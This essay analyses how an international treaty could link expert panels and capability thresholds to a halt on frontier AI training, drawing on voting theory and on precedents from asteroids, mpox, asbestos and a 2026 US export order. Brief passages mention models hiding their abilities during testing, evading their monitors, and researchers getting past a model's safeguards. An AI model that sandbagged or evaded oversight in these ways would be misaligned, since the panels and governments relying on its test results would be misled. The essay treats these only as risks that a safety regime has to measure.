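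Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. It can also fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A developer would take eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, which is less time than many panels need to arrange a meeting.

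The main objection is that loss reflects only pretraining. Replying for Anthropic, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and listed drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference in capability came from later training by trial and error, and a limit on loss alone would give companies a reason to do more of it.

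Kaplan would track three things together: a model's score on a general capability index, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up research. This would miss less than tracking only one, but a panel would have three numbers to assess, two of them hard to measure, and governments would have to decide whether crossing one threshold was enough to trigger a halt.

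### Disputes about which line matters

The strongest objection to thresholds is that they only move the disagreement, because the choice of what to measure depends on the threat model, and experts do not agree on that. Someone who fears that novices will build weapons wants a threshold for biological tests. Someone who fears an uncontrollable burst of self-improvement wants one for research automation and may regard the biological tests as a distraction. A critic who blames incidents on careless companies would prefer one for security failures, and someone who thinks loss of control is impossible sees no reason for any threshold that leads to a halt.

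The argument over loss shows how this happens even among people who all want limits. Within hours of Pachocki's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models are equally good and each has a total loss of 700 on the same passage. A company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens gets an average loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 gets 0.56 and appears much closer to a common limit. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, objected more fundamentally that companies could game the measure and that it was the wrong thing to restrict.

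There is also no agreed scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, while one more point on an AI test can mean a trivial advance or a huge one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, made the sharper point that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of loss. If that is right, any numerical threshold for AI is partly arbitrary. The 1% threshold for asteroids is arbitrary too, but astronomers know what that figure means.

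Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this, because a treaty could contain several thresholds, each of which some parties think unnecessary. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set a sensible standard for such rules, which is that experts should largely agree on how a definition applies even if they disagree about how much the activities it covers advance AI. They were helping to define a limit on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate such a limit with a company that cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Checking a percentage doesn't require agreement on when AI becomes dangerous, although auditors would have to stop companies from relabelling their work.

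### Agreeing before anyone knows whom a line will bind

Defenders also argue that people accept a fair rule more easily when it is set before they know whether it will hurt them. When the asteroid network chose its 1% threshold, no country knew which asteroid would first cross it or where that asteroid might fall. In January 2025, the possible impact sites for 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. If governments had been choosing the threshold then, those along the path might have wanted a lower one and the rest might not have cared.

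Much of this uncertainty is already gone for AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so every government knows roughly which countries a halt would affect first. They don't know which company will reach the threshold or when. That uncertainty may still help the two countries bargain if each thinks the other is equally likely to get there first, but it gives a country that expects to lead little reason to sign an agreement.

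Anthropic's commitments show what can happen to thresholds fixed in advance as models approach them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company undertook to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to protect against them. The dangerous levels it described were then well beyond its models. In February 2026, when it was one of the leading developers, it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. Kaplan told Time magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy provided for a delay if the company's leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Critics cited the change in an open letter in November, which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

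As defenders of thresholds would predict, the promise was easy to make early, but Anthropic abandoned it before it might have become hard to keep. This does not refute the defenders, because Anthropic had bound only itself and could rewrite its policy without asking anyone. It said it changed course because others would carry on, which is the reason a treaty is supposed to remove. The case does count against relying on a treaty that leaves out a serious competitor, because the parties would soon have the same reason to change their minds.

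Anthropic's later conduct is mixed. In late November it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself, according to Faisal. Its leaders made that decision without a fixed threshold. Since June Anthropic has also urged legislators to lower the regulatory threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Companies may accept a binding threshold when crossing it means more reporting and outside scrutiny, but this is weak evidence that they would accept one that stops their training.

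A treaty would make it harder to change the threshold quietly, but most treaties allow states to leave. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A halt agreement with the same clause would let a government give notice as its leading developer neared the threshold and leave at about the time the next training run ended.

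## Which reporting rule makes the less costly mistakes

Even if everyone sticks to a halt clause, it can trigger a halt too easily or not easily enough. No rule avoids both mistakes, but for voting rules we can calculate how often an idealised panel would make each one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result on how likely a group is to choose the correct one of two answers by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021)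 compares the votes to tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. A few tosses can easily mislead, but over thousands of tosses the share of correct results settles near the coin's bias, which is above half.

Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* separates two often confused conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable and that huge groups are infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the second untenable for real groups. The jury theorem also applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on how the group votes. Whether a system can evade its developer's control meets this condition, but whether training should stop meets it only if the voters have first agreed how to weigh the downsides.

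Take a panel of nine independent members, each of whom is right 70% of the time whether or not the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that a member votes "danger", which is 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine vote "danger" is C(9, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(9 − *k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members from nine. Adding up the terms from the required number of votes to nine gives these results:

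| Votes required | Real danger reported | Real danger missed | False alarm when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine (simple majority) | 90.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Six of nine (two-thirds) | 73.0% | 27.0% | 2.5% |
| Nine of nine (unanimity) | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.002% |

A single member would make each mistake 30% of the time, so a simple majority makes both less often. Unanimity nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses real dangers far more often than a single member would. A panel that works by consensus would fall between these two rules, depending on how readily members who doubt a sentence let it pass.

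A halt rule can combine a vote with a measured threshold, such as a test score, in two ways. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the panel's. If a halt requires both the test and a simple majority, the rule catches 72% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. If either one is enough, it catches 98% but gives a false alarm 28% of the time. The errors would probably not be independent, though, because a model that hides its abilities during testing also misleads the experts who read the results.

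### Evidence that misleads everyone

Secret ballots stop members from influencing one another's votes, but they do not make the members' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that push votes the same way: shared evidence, concepts, methods and hypotheses, and even heat or noise in the room. Members of an AI panel would read the same test logs, often ones the developer had chosen to release, and many would have learned to think about the risk from the same few papers.

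Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, and each member is then right 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each member is right only 30% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%.

| Votes required | Real danger reported | False alarm when there is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| Six of nine | 73.7% | 14.8% |
| Nine of nine | 10.7% | 0.8% |

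The simple majority now makes about twice as many mistakes, but the larger change is that requiring six votes instead of five cuts false alarms by only a quarter, down from three-quarters. Adding members would not help. A panel of thousands would nearly always be right when the evidence was sound and wrong when it was not, so it would be right about 80% of the time, no more often than the panel of nine.

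Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that panel members judge independently and that each is right more than half the time. Theorists can restore independence by considering each body of evidence separately, but when the evidence misleads, the members do worse than a coin toss, which breaks the second assumption. The two assumptions are therefore seldom both true. A panel would probably gain more from new evidence, such as a test that a second team designed without seeing the first, than from another ten experts reading the same logs.

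The example also assumes that members are equally accurate whether or not there is danger. If scientists tend to err on the side of least drama, as Brysse and colleagues believe, they will recognise safety more reliably than danger. Suppose members are right 90% of the time when there is no danger but only 50% of the time when there is. Their average is still 70%, but a simple majority would now miss half of all real dangers. Requiring only three votes of nine would catch 91% of them and raise a false alarm 5.3% of the time when there is no danger. Both rates are better than the simple majority's in the original example. If experts are reluctant to raise the alarm, a treaty should therefore require fewer of them to do so, and a minority may be enough. Nobody has measured whether AI experts are reluctant, and some of the best-known ones plainly are not.

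### Voting as if everyone else had voted yes

So far each member has voted according to their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, the political economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked what jurors would do if they considered when their votes mattered. Under unanimity, one member's vote affects the outcome only if the other eight have all voted "danger". A member whose own evidence is reassuring might reason that, if their vote matters, eight colleagues have seen something alarming and are probably right, and so vote "danger" too.

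If everyone reasoned this way all the time, the votes would carry no information and nobody should defer to them. The stable outcome is in between. Members with alarming evidence always vote "danger", and members with reassuring evidence do so with some probability *s* that leaves them indifferent between the two votes. For nine members who begin at even odds and regard both mistakes as equally bad, the condition is

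((0.7 + 0.3*s*) / (0.3 + 0.7*s*))⁸ = 0.7 / 0.3,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.77. The left side is how strongly eight "danger" votes point to a real danger, and the right side is how strongly the member's own evidence points the other way. The panel would then report a real danger 52% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time. A simple majority, under which the same members have no reason to vote against their own evidence, catches 90.1% with 9.9% false alarms. Unanimity is worse on both kinds of error, although people usually defend it as protection against false alarms.

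The result depends on how sure members want to be before supporting a halt. If they wanted to be 90% sure, unanimity would produce false alarms only 0.5% of the time but miss 85% of real dangers. More generally, Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as a jury grows, both kinds of error shrink towards zero under any fixed majority short of unanimity, but neither does under unanimity.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors talk before they vote. If they hold a straw poll, they can pool their evidence and vote together on what it shows, so unanimity does as well as a majority. He also found that jurors have less reason to vote against their own evidence if acquittal must be unanimous too, with a new trial when they reach neither verdict. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that many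 participants did vote against their own evidence under unanimity, much as the theory predicts. But their groups still made fewer mistakes equivalent to convicting an innocent person than groups deciding by majority.

Coughlan's reply is somewhat persuasive for an AI panel, because its members would deliberate for months. But it works only if members have similar standards of proof, since otherwise some could gain by misleading the others in a straw poll. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, found that when members are unsure of one another's leanings, unanimity makes honest discussion harder than majority rule does. An AI panel would be closer to this case than to Coughlan's, because members would know that some colleagues want a halt and others dread one. Strategic voting is therefore a reason to distrust a unanimity rule on such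 a panel, though the experiment suggests that the damage may be mostly missed alarms.

### The loss that a halt prevents

These error rates don't show which rule is best, because a missed alarm and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. The decision rule applied earlier to the forecasters' estimates can also be used here. It calls for a halt when the expected loss the halt prevents, *r* × *p* × *L*, exceeds the loss it causes, *C*. As before, *p* is the probability of catastrophe without a halt, *r* is the share of that risk a halt would remove, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. The threshold for *p* is therefore *C* / (*r* × *L*).

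The cost of a halt includes lost benefits to the public as well as companies' lost revenue. The ITIF (2026), an American think tank that supports technological innovation, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. It is also easy to overestimate *r*, because a two-year halt that only postpones the same training run removes little of the risk unless researchers use the time to find better methods of control.

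We can convert the rule into a number of votes. If members are independent and each is right 70% of the time, each vote for danger multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each vote against divides them by 7/3. So *k* votes for danger out of nine multiply the odds by (7/3)^(2*k* − 9). Suppose two governments both put the risk at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) before the panel votes, and both think a halt would halve it.

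| Votes for danger | Probability that the danger is real | A halt is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.4% | 485 times as much as the halt |
| Four | 2.2% | 91 times |
| Five | 10.9% | 18 times |
| Six | 40.1% | 5 times |
| Seven | 78.4% | 2.5 times |

A government that thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a halt should want three votes, a minority of the panel, to be enough to trigger a halt. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad should require six votes, or two-thirds of the panel, even if the two governments agree on every fact and probability.

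The ratio can depend on who estimates it and on the kind of catastrophe. A country with leading AI companies would bear far more of *C* than a country with none. Someone who counts the generations that extinction would prevent will estimate a far higher *L* than someone who counts only people now alive. Few people would call human extinction only ten times as bad as a halt, but a halt could easily cost more than a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. That much damage was enough to count as catastrophic in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

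The table assumes that members' votes are independent. With the shared evidence described earlier, nine votes out of nine would raise a 5% risk to about 41%, while nine independent votes would raise it to 99%. A government should therefore find out where the members got their evidence before relying on a large majority. It should also ask for the vote count, because under a simple majority five votes and eight votes both produce a finding of danger, but for independent members they imply probabilities of 10.9% and 95%.

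### Alarms that repeat

If a standing panel votes once a year and its errors are independent from year to year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years of safe training is 65% under a simple majority, 23% under a two-thirds rule and 0.02% under unanimity. Real panels keep many of the same members and methods, so their errors would cluster, with some panels repeating the same false alarm and others going ten years without one.

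Repetition helps less with missed alarms. If the danger were real throughout, a panel that required unanimity would still have a 66% chance of raising no alarm in all ten years, and the catastrophe could happen sooner.

Each false alarm causes a loss of *C* and may also make governments less willing to comply with the next halt. Weather warnings provide some evidence of this second effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Tornado warnings are frequent and easy to obey, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a worldwide halt, but false alarms would plausibly reduce compliance there too.

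Adding this to the stopping rule gives

*r* × *p* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*₂ × *L*,

where *p*₂ is the probability of a later catastrophe and *d* is how much less of that later risk a halt would remove once governments had lost trust in the panel. With *r* at one half and *L* at 1,000 times *C*, the original threshold was 0.2%. If *p*₂ is 1% and a false alarm would cut the effect of the next halt from one half to one quarter, the threshold rises to about 0.7%.

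Credibility still matters when the stakes are enormous, though people who fear extinction sometimes assume otherwise. The last term also contains *L*, so the threshold in this example never drops below about 0.5%, however large *L* becomes. A panel that wants to prevent a catastrophe has to save some trust for when the evidence is strongest. Saving it forever would also be a mistake, and the formula does not justify doing so.

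Governments may also mistake a correct alarm for a false one, because no catastrophe follows a successful halt. Starting with a short pause and extending it only if further tests confirm the danger would lower *C* and probably reduce the loss of trust.

### Requiring agreement that AI is safe

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition that would end only after a "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and strong public support. Experts would therefore have to agree on safety to lift a halt, instead of agreeing on danger to start one. A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasts the prohibition with the open letter of 2023, which asked only for a temporary pause.

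In a newsletter, the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates and prominent AI researchers such as Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list shows wide support for waiting, but not what the signatories would accept as proof of safety.

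Under the statement's condition, deadlock keeps the prohibition in force. If training continues until all nine members of the panel find danger, the panel lets a dangerous system go ahead 96% of the time. If training stays banned until all nine find it safe, that falls to 0.002%, but the panel also keeps a safe system banned 96% of the time. If only two-thirds must find it safe, the panel lets a dangerous system go ahead 2.5% of the time and keeps a safe one banned 27% of the time. The burden of proof matters most on panels that are hardest to bring to agreement. Under a simple majority of nine it makes no difference, because five or more votes for danger always leave fewer than five for safety.

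The stopping rule suggests that the reversal makes sense if a catastrophe is irreversible and a delay is not. Wrongly keeping the ban for another year then loses one year of benefits, while wrongly lifting it may lose everything. But a developer needs only one wrong finding of safety. If the panel votes every year and its errors are independent, a two-thirds rule has a 23% chance of clearing a dangerous system at least once in ten years. A condition that is easy enough to meet in a reasonable time may therefore be too easy with annual votes.

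One common objection is that scientists cannot agree that superintelligence is safe when nobody is allowed to build it. Supporters can answer that researchers could study control methods on weaker systems, but researchers would still have to extrapolate to stronger ones, and experts disagree most about such extrapolations. Another objection is that "broad" has no numerical threshold. If it means nearly everyone, a small group who think control is impossible could keep the ban permanently. Even some people who favour strict limits want the prohibited capabilities spelled out, since companies and courts would need to know what counts as superintelligence.

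### The ban without an exit

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. The bill does not adopt the statement's condition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, distinguishes between a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The sponsors' summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, names no scientific finding that would lift the ban.

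The pause would be temporary, unlike the ban. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Developers would therefore carry part of the burden of proof, and a regulator would judge whether they had met it. A board of experts would advise the department, but nothing in the sponsors' summary makes the ban or the pause depend on the board's agreement.

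An earlier draft moratorium on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) does quote the statement in its findings, where legislators set out their reasons for a law.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the superintelligence bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who criticizes the bill, is open to a pause that might last for years but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects that only another act of Congress could undo the ban. Such a ban would never clear a dangerous system by mistake, but if researchers found a reliable method of control, it would keep denying people the benefits of superintelligence until Congress lifted it.

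Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a complaint about false alarms, objecting to a ban on systems for harm they could do but have not yet done. The bill also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. The objection is fair if people can recover from the danger, but if they cannot, waiting for the harm guarantees a missed alarm. It is harder to answer the article's narrower point that a trigger existing models already meet cannot distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

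Marcus prefers wording from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more capable general systems only once they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control them. The burden of proof would still fall on developers, but one body would decide, so a few holdouts elsewhere in the field could not prolong the ban. The rule would also give companies a reason to fund research on control. The authority would still have to decide what counts as high assurance. If it accepted a 1% chance of being wrong about each system and cleared 20 systems whose risks were independent, it would have an 18% chance of clearing at least one that its developer could not control.

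## Whether governments would act on a divided panel

Governments would have to carry out a halt, and those with the leading AI companies would lose the most from it. Two cases from outside AI suggest that whether governments act depends at least as much on who has the power to decide after the experts report as on whether the experts agree.

### The split over mpox

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on outbreaks that may cross borders. They let the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declare an international emergency if an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General first.

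In 2022 mpox reached dozens of countries that had not reported it before. WHO's emergency committee met on 23 June and advised against declaring an emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, accepted the advice, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). He called the advice a consensus, although he had also disclosed that 11 members thought the outbreak did not qualify as an emergency and three thought it did.

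Four weeks later, with reported cases up from about 3,000 to about 14,500, Tedros called the committee back. This time nine members opposed declaring an emergency, six supported it, and they could not agree on any advice. According to the meeting report (WHO, 2022), supporters argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the legal definition, that the true number of cases was probably higher, and that nobody fully understood how the virus was now spreading. Opponents answered that the illness was usually mild, that health workers could still stop it within the group most affected, and that cases were levelling off in some countries. They also feared that an emergency would increase stigma and create unnecessary demand for vaccines.

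Much of the disagreement was therefore about the effects of a declaration rather than the disease. If an AI panel's finding could start a halt, its members would also be tempted to let the effects of a halt influence their judgment of the risk.

Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July. In the press conference transcript from WHO (2022), he says he acted as a "tie-breaker", although the committee had split nine to six. He also explained that the committee doesn't formally vote, because a vote would be a decision and its job is only to advise. A reporter observed that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation under the current regulations, which date from 2005. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, confirmed this but denied that Tedros had gone against the committee, since it had reached no consensus.

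The previously divided experts agreed in October that the outbreak still qualified as an emergency, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022).

The declaration's effect on what governments did is harder to show. It came with non-binding recommendations to trace contacts, support the isolation of cases and make vaccines available where they were most needed. About half of the countries reporting cases had already secured the main vaccine by the day it was announced. Think Global Health describes the support Africa received during the emergency, which ended in May 2023, as inadequate. The O'Neill Institute (2024), a health law centre at Georgetown University, writes that urgency faded once the emergency was over in rich countries, even as African cases rose. WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024.

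In 2022 the WHO Director-General declared mpox an international emergency even though his advisory committee was divided, because the decision was his to make. But the declaration mainly asked governments to protect their own people, and those that no longer felt threatened lost interest. Governments accept this authority partly because a declaration requires so little of them, and they would be much more reluctant to let one official stop an industry.

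### Chrysotile and the veto

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with 167 parties, covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Once the parties list a chemical, exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. Listing a chemical does not ban it, as several delegates stressed in a draft meeting report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). A committee of experts recommends chemicals for the list, and the parties add them by consensus.

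Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a cancer-causing mineral fibre used in roofing and cement. The experts recommended listing it, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met all the criteria. They have still not listed it, because a few governments object whenever it comes up.

The countries opposed to listing chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention have changed over time. Insurance Journal (2011) named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam. By 2013 Canada had dropped out and Russia, India and Zimbabwe had joined, according to The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*. Only Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe objected in 2015, according to Larson's *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos* (2015). After another attempt failed in 2017, the public health researcher Arthur Frank complained of "the tyranny of the minority" in Chemistry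 World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. In 2019 the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile", a Moscow-based group that defends the mineral, credited ten countries with keeping it off the list. Its statement, *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos*, calls chrysotile the safest commercial fibre.

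In May 2023 some governments tried to get around the veto. They proposed a second list, to which the parties could add a chemical by a three-quarters vote if they couldn't reach consensus on adding it to the main one. The change would have bound only countries that ratified it, so the objectors could have stayed out, according to a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023). But creating the second list also required a three-quarters vote, which meant 99 of 132 parties. In a secret ballot, 92 parties (70%) voted for it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023).

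The parties tried again to list chrysotile in May 2025, but six opposed it and the conference moved the question to its next meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The parties usually meet every two years, so the next attempt should come in 2027. They listed two of the ten recommended chemicals on the 2025 agenda. Kazakhstan also proposed, but later withdrew, a rule that the conference drop any item it had not settled after three ordinary meetings. Under that rule, a country could have removed a chemical from the agenda by blocking it three times.

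The experts' recommendation on chrysotile was very clear, and governments had accepted the reasons for it. By contrast, the parties to the Stockholm Convention restricted endosulfan after the convention's review committee had repeatedly split. The disputed chrysotile measure is also mild, since it is only a paperwork requirement. Some delegates fear that listing acts as an indirect barrier to trade, though at the 2025 meeting one representative cited a study of certain pesticides that found no conclusive evidence of this. If a few governments will block such a mild measure for two decades to protect an export, a treaty that lets any government veto a halt is unlikely to produce one.

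### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even without a veto, governments that have promised to act together may each prefer to leave the costs to the others, and uncertainty can make this worse. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with a laboratory game in which players could pay to keep their group from crossing a dangerous threshold. The experiment varied whether players knew where the threshold was and whether they knew how much they would lose by crossing it.

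The abstract of *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* describes collective action to avoid the threshold as "virtually assured" when players knew where it was. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

A simplified example shows why. Ten countries can buy units of safety for one coin each, and every country loses 30 coins if the group buys too few. If everyone knows that 100 units are enough and nine countries have bought ten each, the tenth will pay ten coins to avoid losing 30. It will still pay if the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 40 coins, because the average is the same.

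Now suppose the number of units needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth three coins to the ten countries together, but only 0.3 coins to the country that buys the unit, which is less than the unit costs. Each country therefore does best by letting the others pay, and the group ends up unprotected.

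A narrower range restores the incentive. If the threshold lies between 90 and 110, each unit within the range lowers the chance of disaster by five points, which is worth 1.5 coins to its buyer. More generally, if the range is *w* units wide and each country would lose *D* coins, a unit is worth *D*/*w* to its buyer, so paying makes sense only if *w* is smaller than *D*. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

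The risk from AI is probably too uncertain for many governments to act on a divided panel's findings. Experts dispute which capabilities would make a system uncontrollable and how close current systems are to having them. Related experiments suggest that cooperation suffers most when players don't know how likely each possible threshold is. Players facing an uncertain threshold also tended to contribute less than they had pledged.

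A treaty can set a legal limit, such as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, but governments will know that the danger need not begin exactly there, so slightly exceeding the limit may look almost harmless. The limit would need inspections and penalties to hold. If governments knew where the danger began, fear of reaching that point could keep them cooperating without either.

By the same formula, if each country stood to lose 300 coins instead of 30, a unit would be worth three coins to its buyer even with the wide range, and every country would have reason to pay. A government that expects extinction may therefore hold back on AI despite great uncertainty about where the danger starts, while one that expects an expensive accident may not. The experiment's finding that uncertainty about losses matters little may not apply to AI, because its players had no reason to disagree about the average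 loss, and governments do.

Laboratory players also risk small sums and cannot inspect or punish one another as states can. Only a few countries could now train a frontier model, which should make cheating easier to detect. In related experiments, groups coped better with an uncertain threshold when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. An early offer by the United States or China to hold back could have a similar effect, though both would find it hard to agree on a fair share.

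### What governments have said about AI panels

The United Nations panel on AI has broad support but no power to trigger any action. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members for three years by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not record a vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

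Newsday reported that the United States objected strongly to the panel. A panel whose finding could stop American companies' training runs would presumably meet more resistance than this one, which is not allowed to prescribe policy. And since most of those companies' competitors are in China, the Assembly's lopsided vote is little evidence of whether a halt would work. Much of the world's frontier training would continue if 117 governments supported a halt and the United States ignored it.

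Two announcements in late 2026 called for common rules on AI, but neither announcement gives a scientific panel the power to start a halt. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Those disclosures and checks could supply evidence that a scientific panel would need to call for a halt.

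### Eighteen days in June

The United States has acted quickly against an AI product without waiting for experts to agree. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government cited national security. Anthropic said the order forced it to take the models down for everyone, days after unveiling them.

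According to Anthropic, the alarm came from researchers at one company, its main cloud provider Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

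Officials were already worried about AI-assisted hacking, and they had a specific demonstration and an existing legal power. They didn't need a panel vote or an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This supports asking panels about narrow, checkable capabilities. A finding that a model's safeguards have failed may prompt a government to act faster than a careful statement about the risk of extinction would.

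The order was still far from a halt, because it restricted who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one. It also served the government's usual interest in keeping dangerous tools from foreigners, whereas an international halt would require it to restrain its own companies for everyone's benefit. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the administration's request, and President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. These steps suggest that the government is willing to intervene but wants to decide for itself when.

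The speed also made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the threat had justified the order or whether 18 days was too long. A government acting alone can also use a safety order to favour one company or put pressure on another. A panel that published its evidence and votes would make this harder, even if it could not compel anyone to act.

### Three links between a finding and a halt

Treaty drafters can link a panel's finding to a halt in at least three ways, and a stronger link requires the panel to be more certain.

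| Link | What the panel would need | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding starts the halt | A result that leaves no room for interpretation | Stop the panel from reaching the finding |
| The halt starts unless a set majority objects | A majority finding with published reasons | Recruit objectors or disable the panel |
| The parties must meet and decide | A credible suspicion, perhaps from a minority | Meet and postpone |

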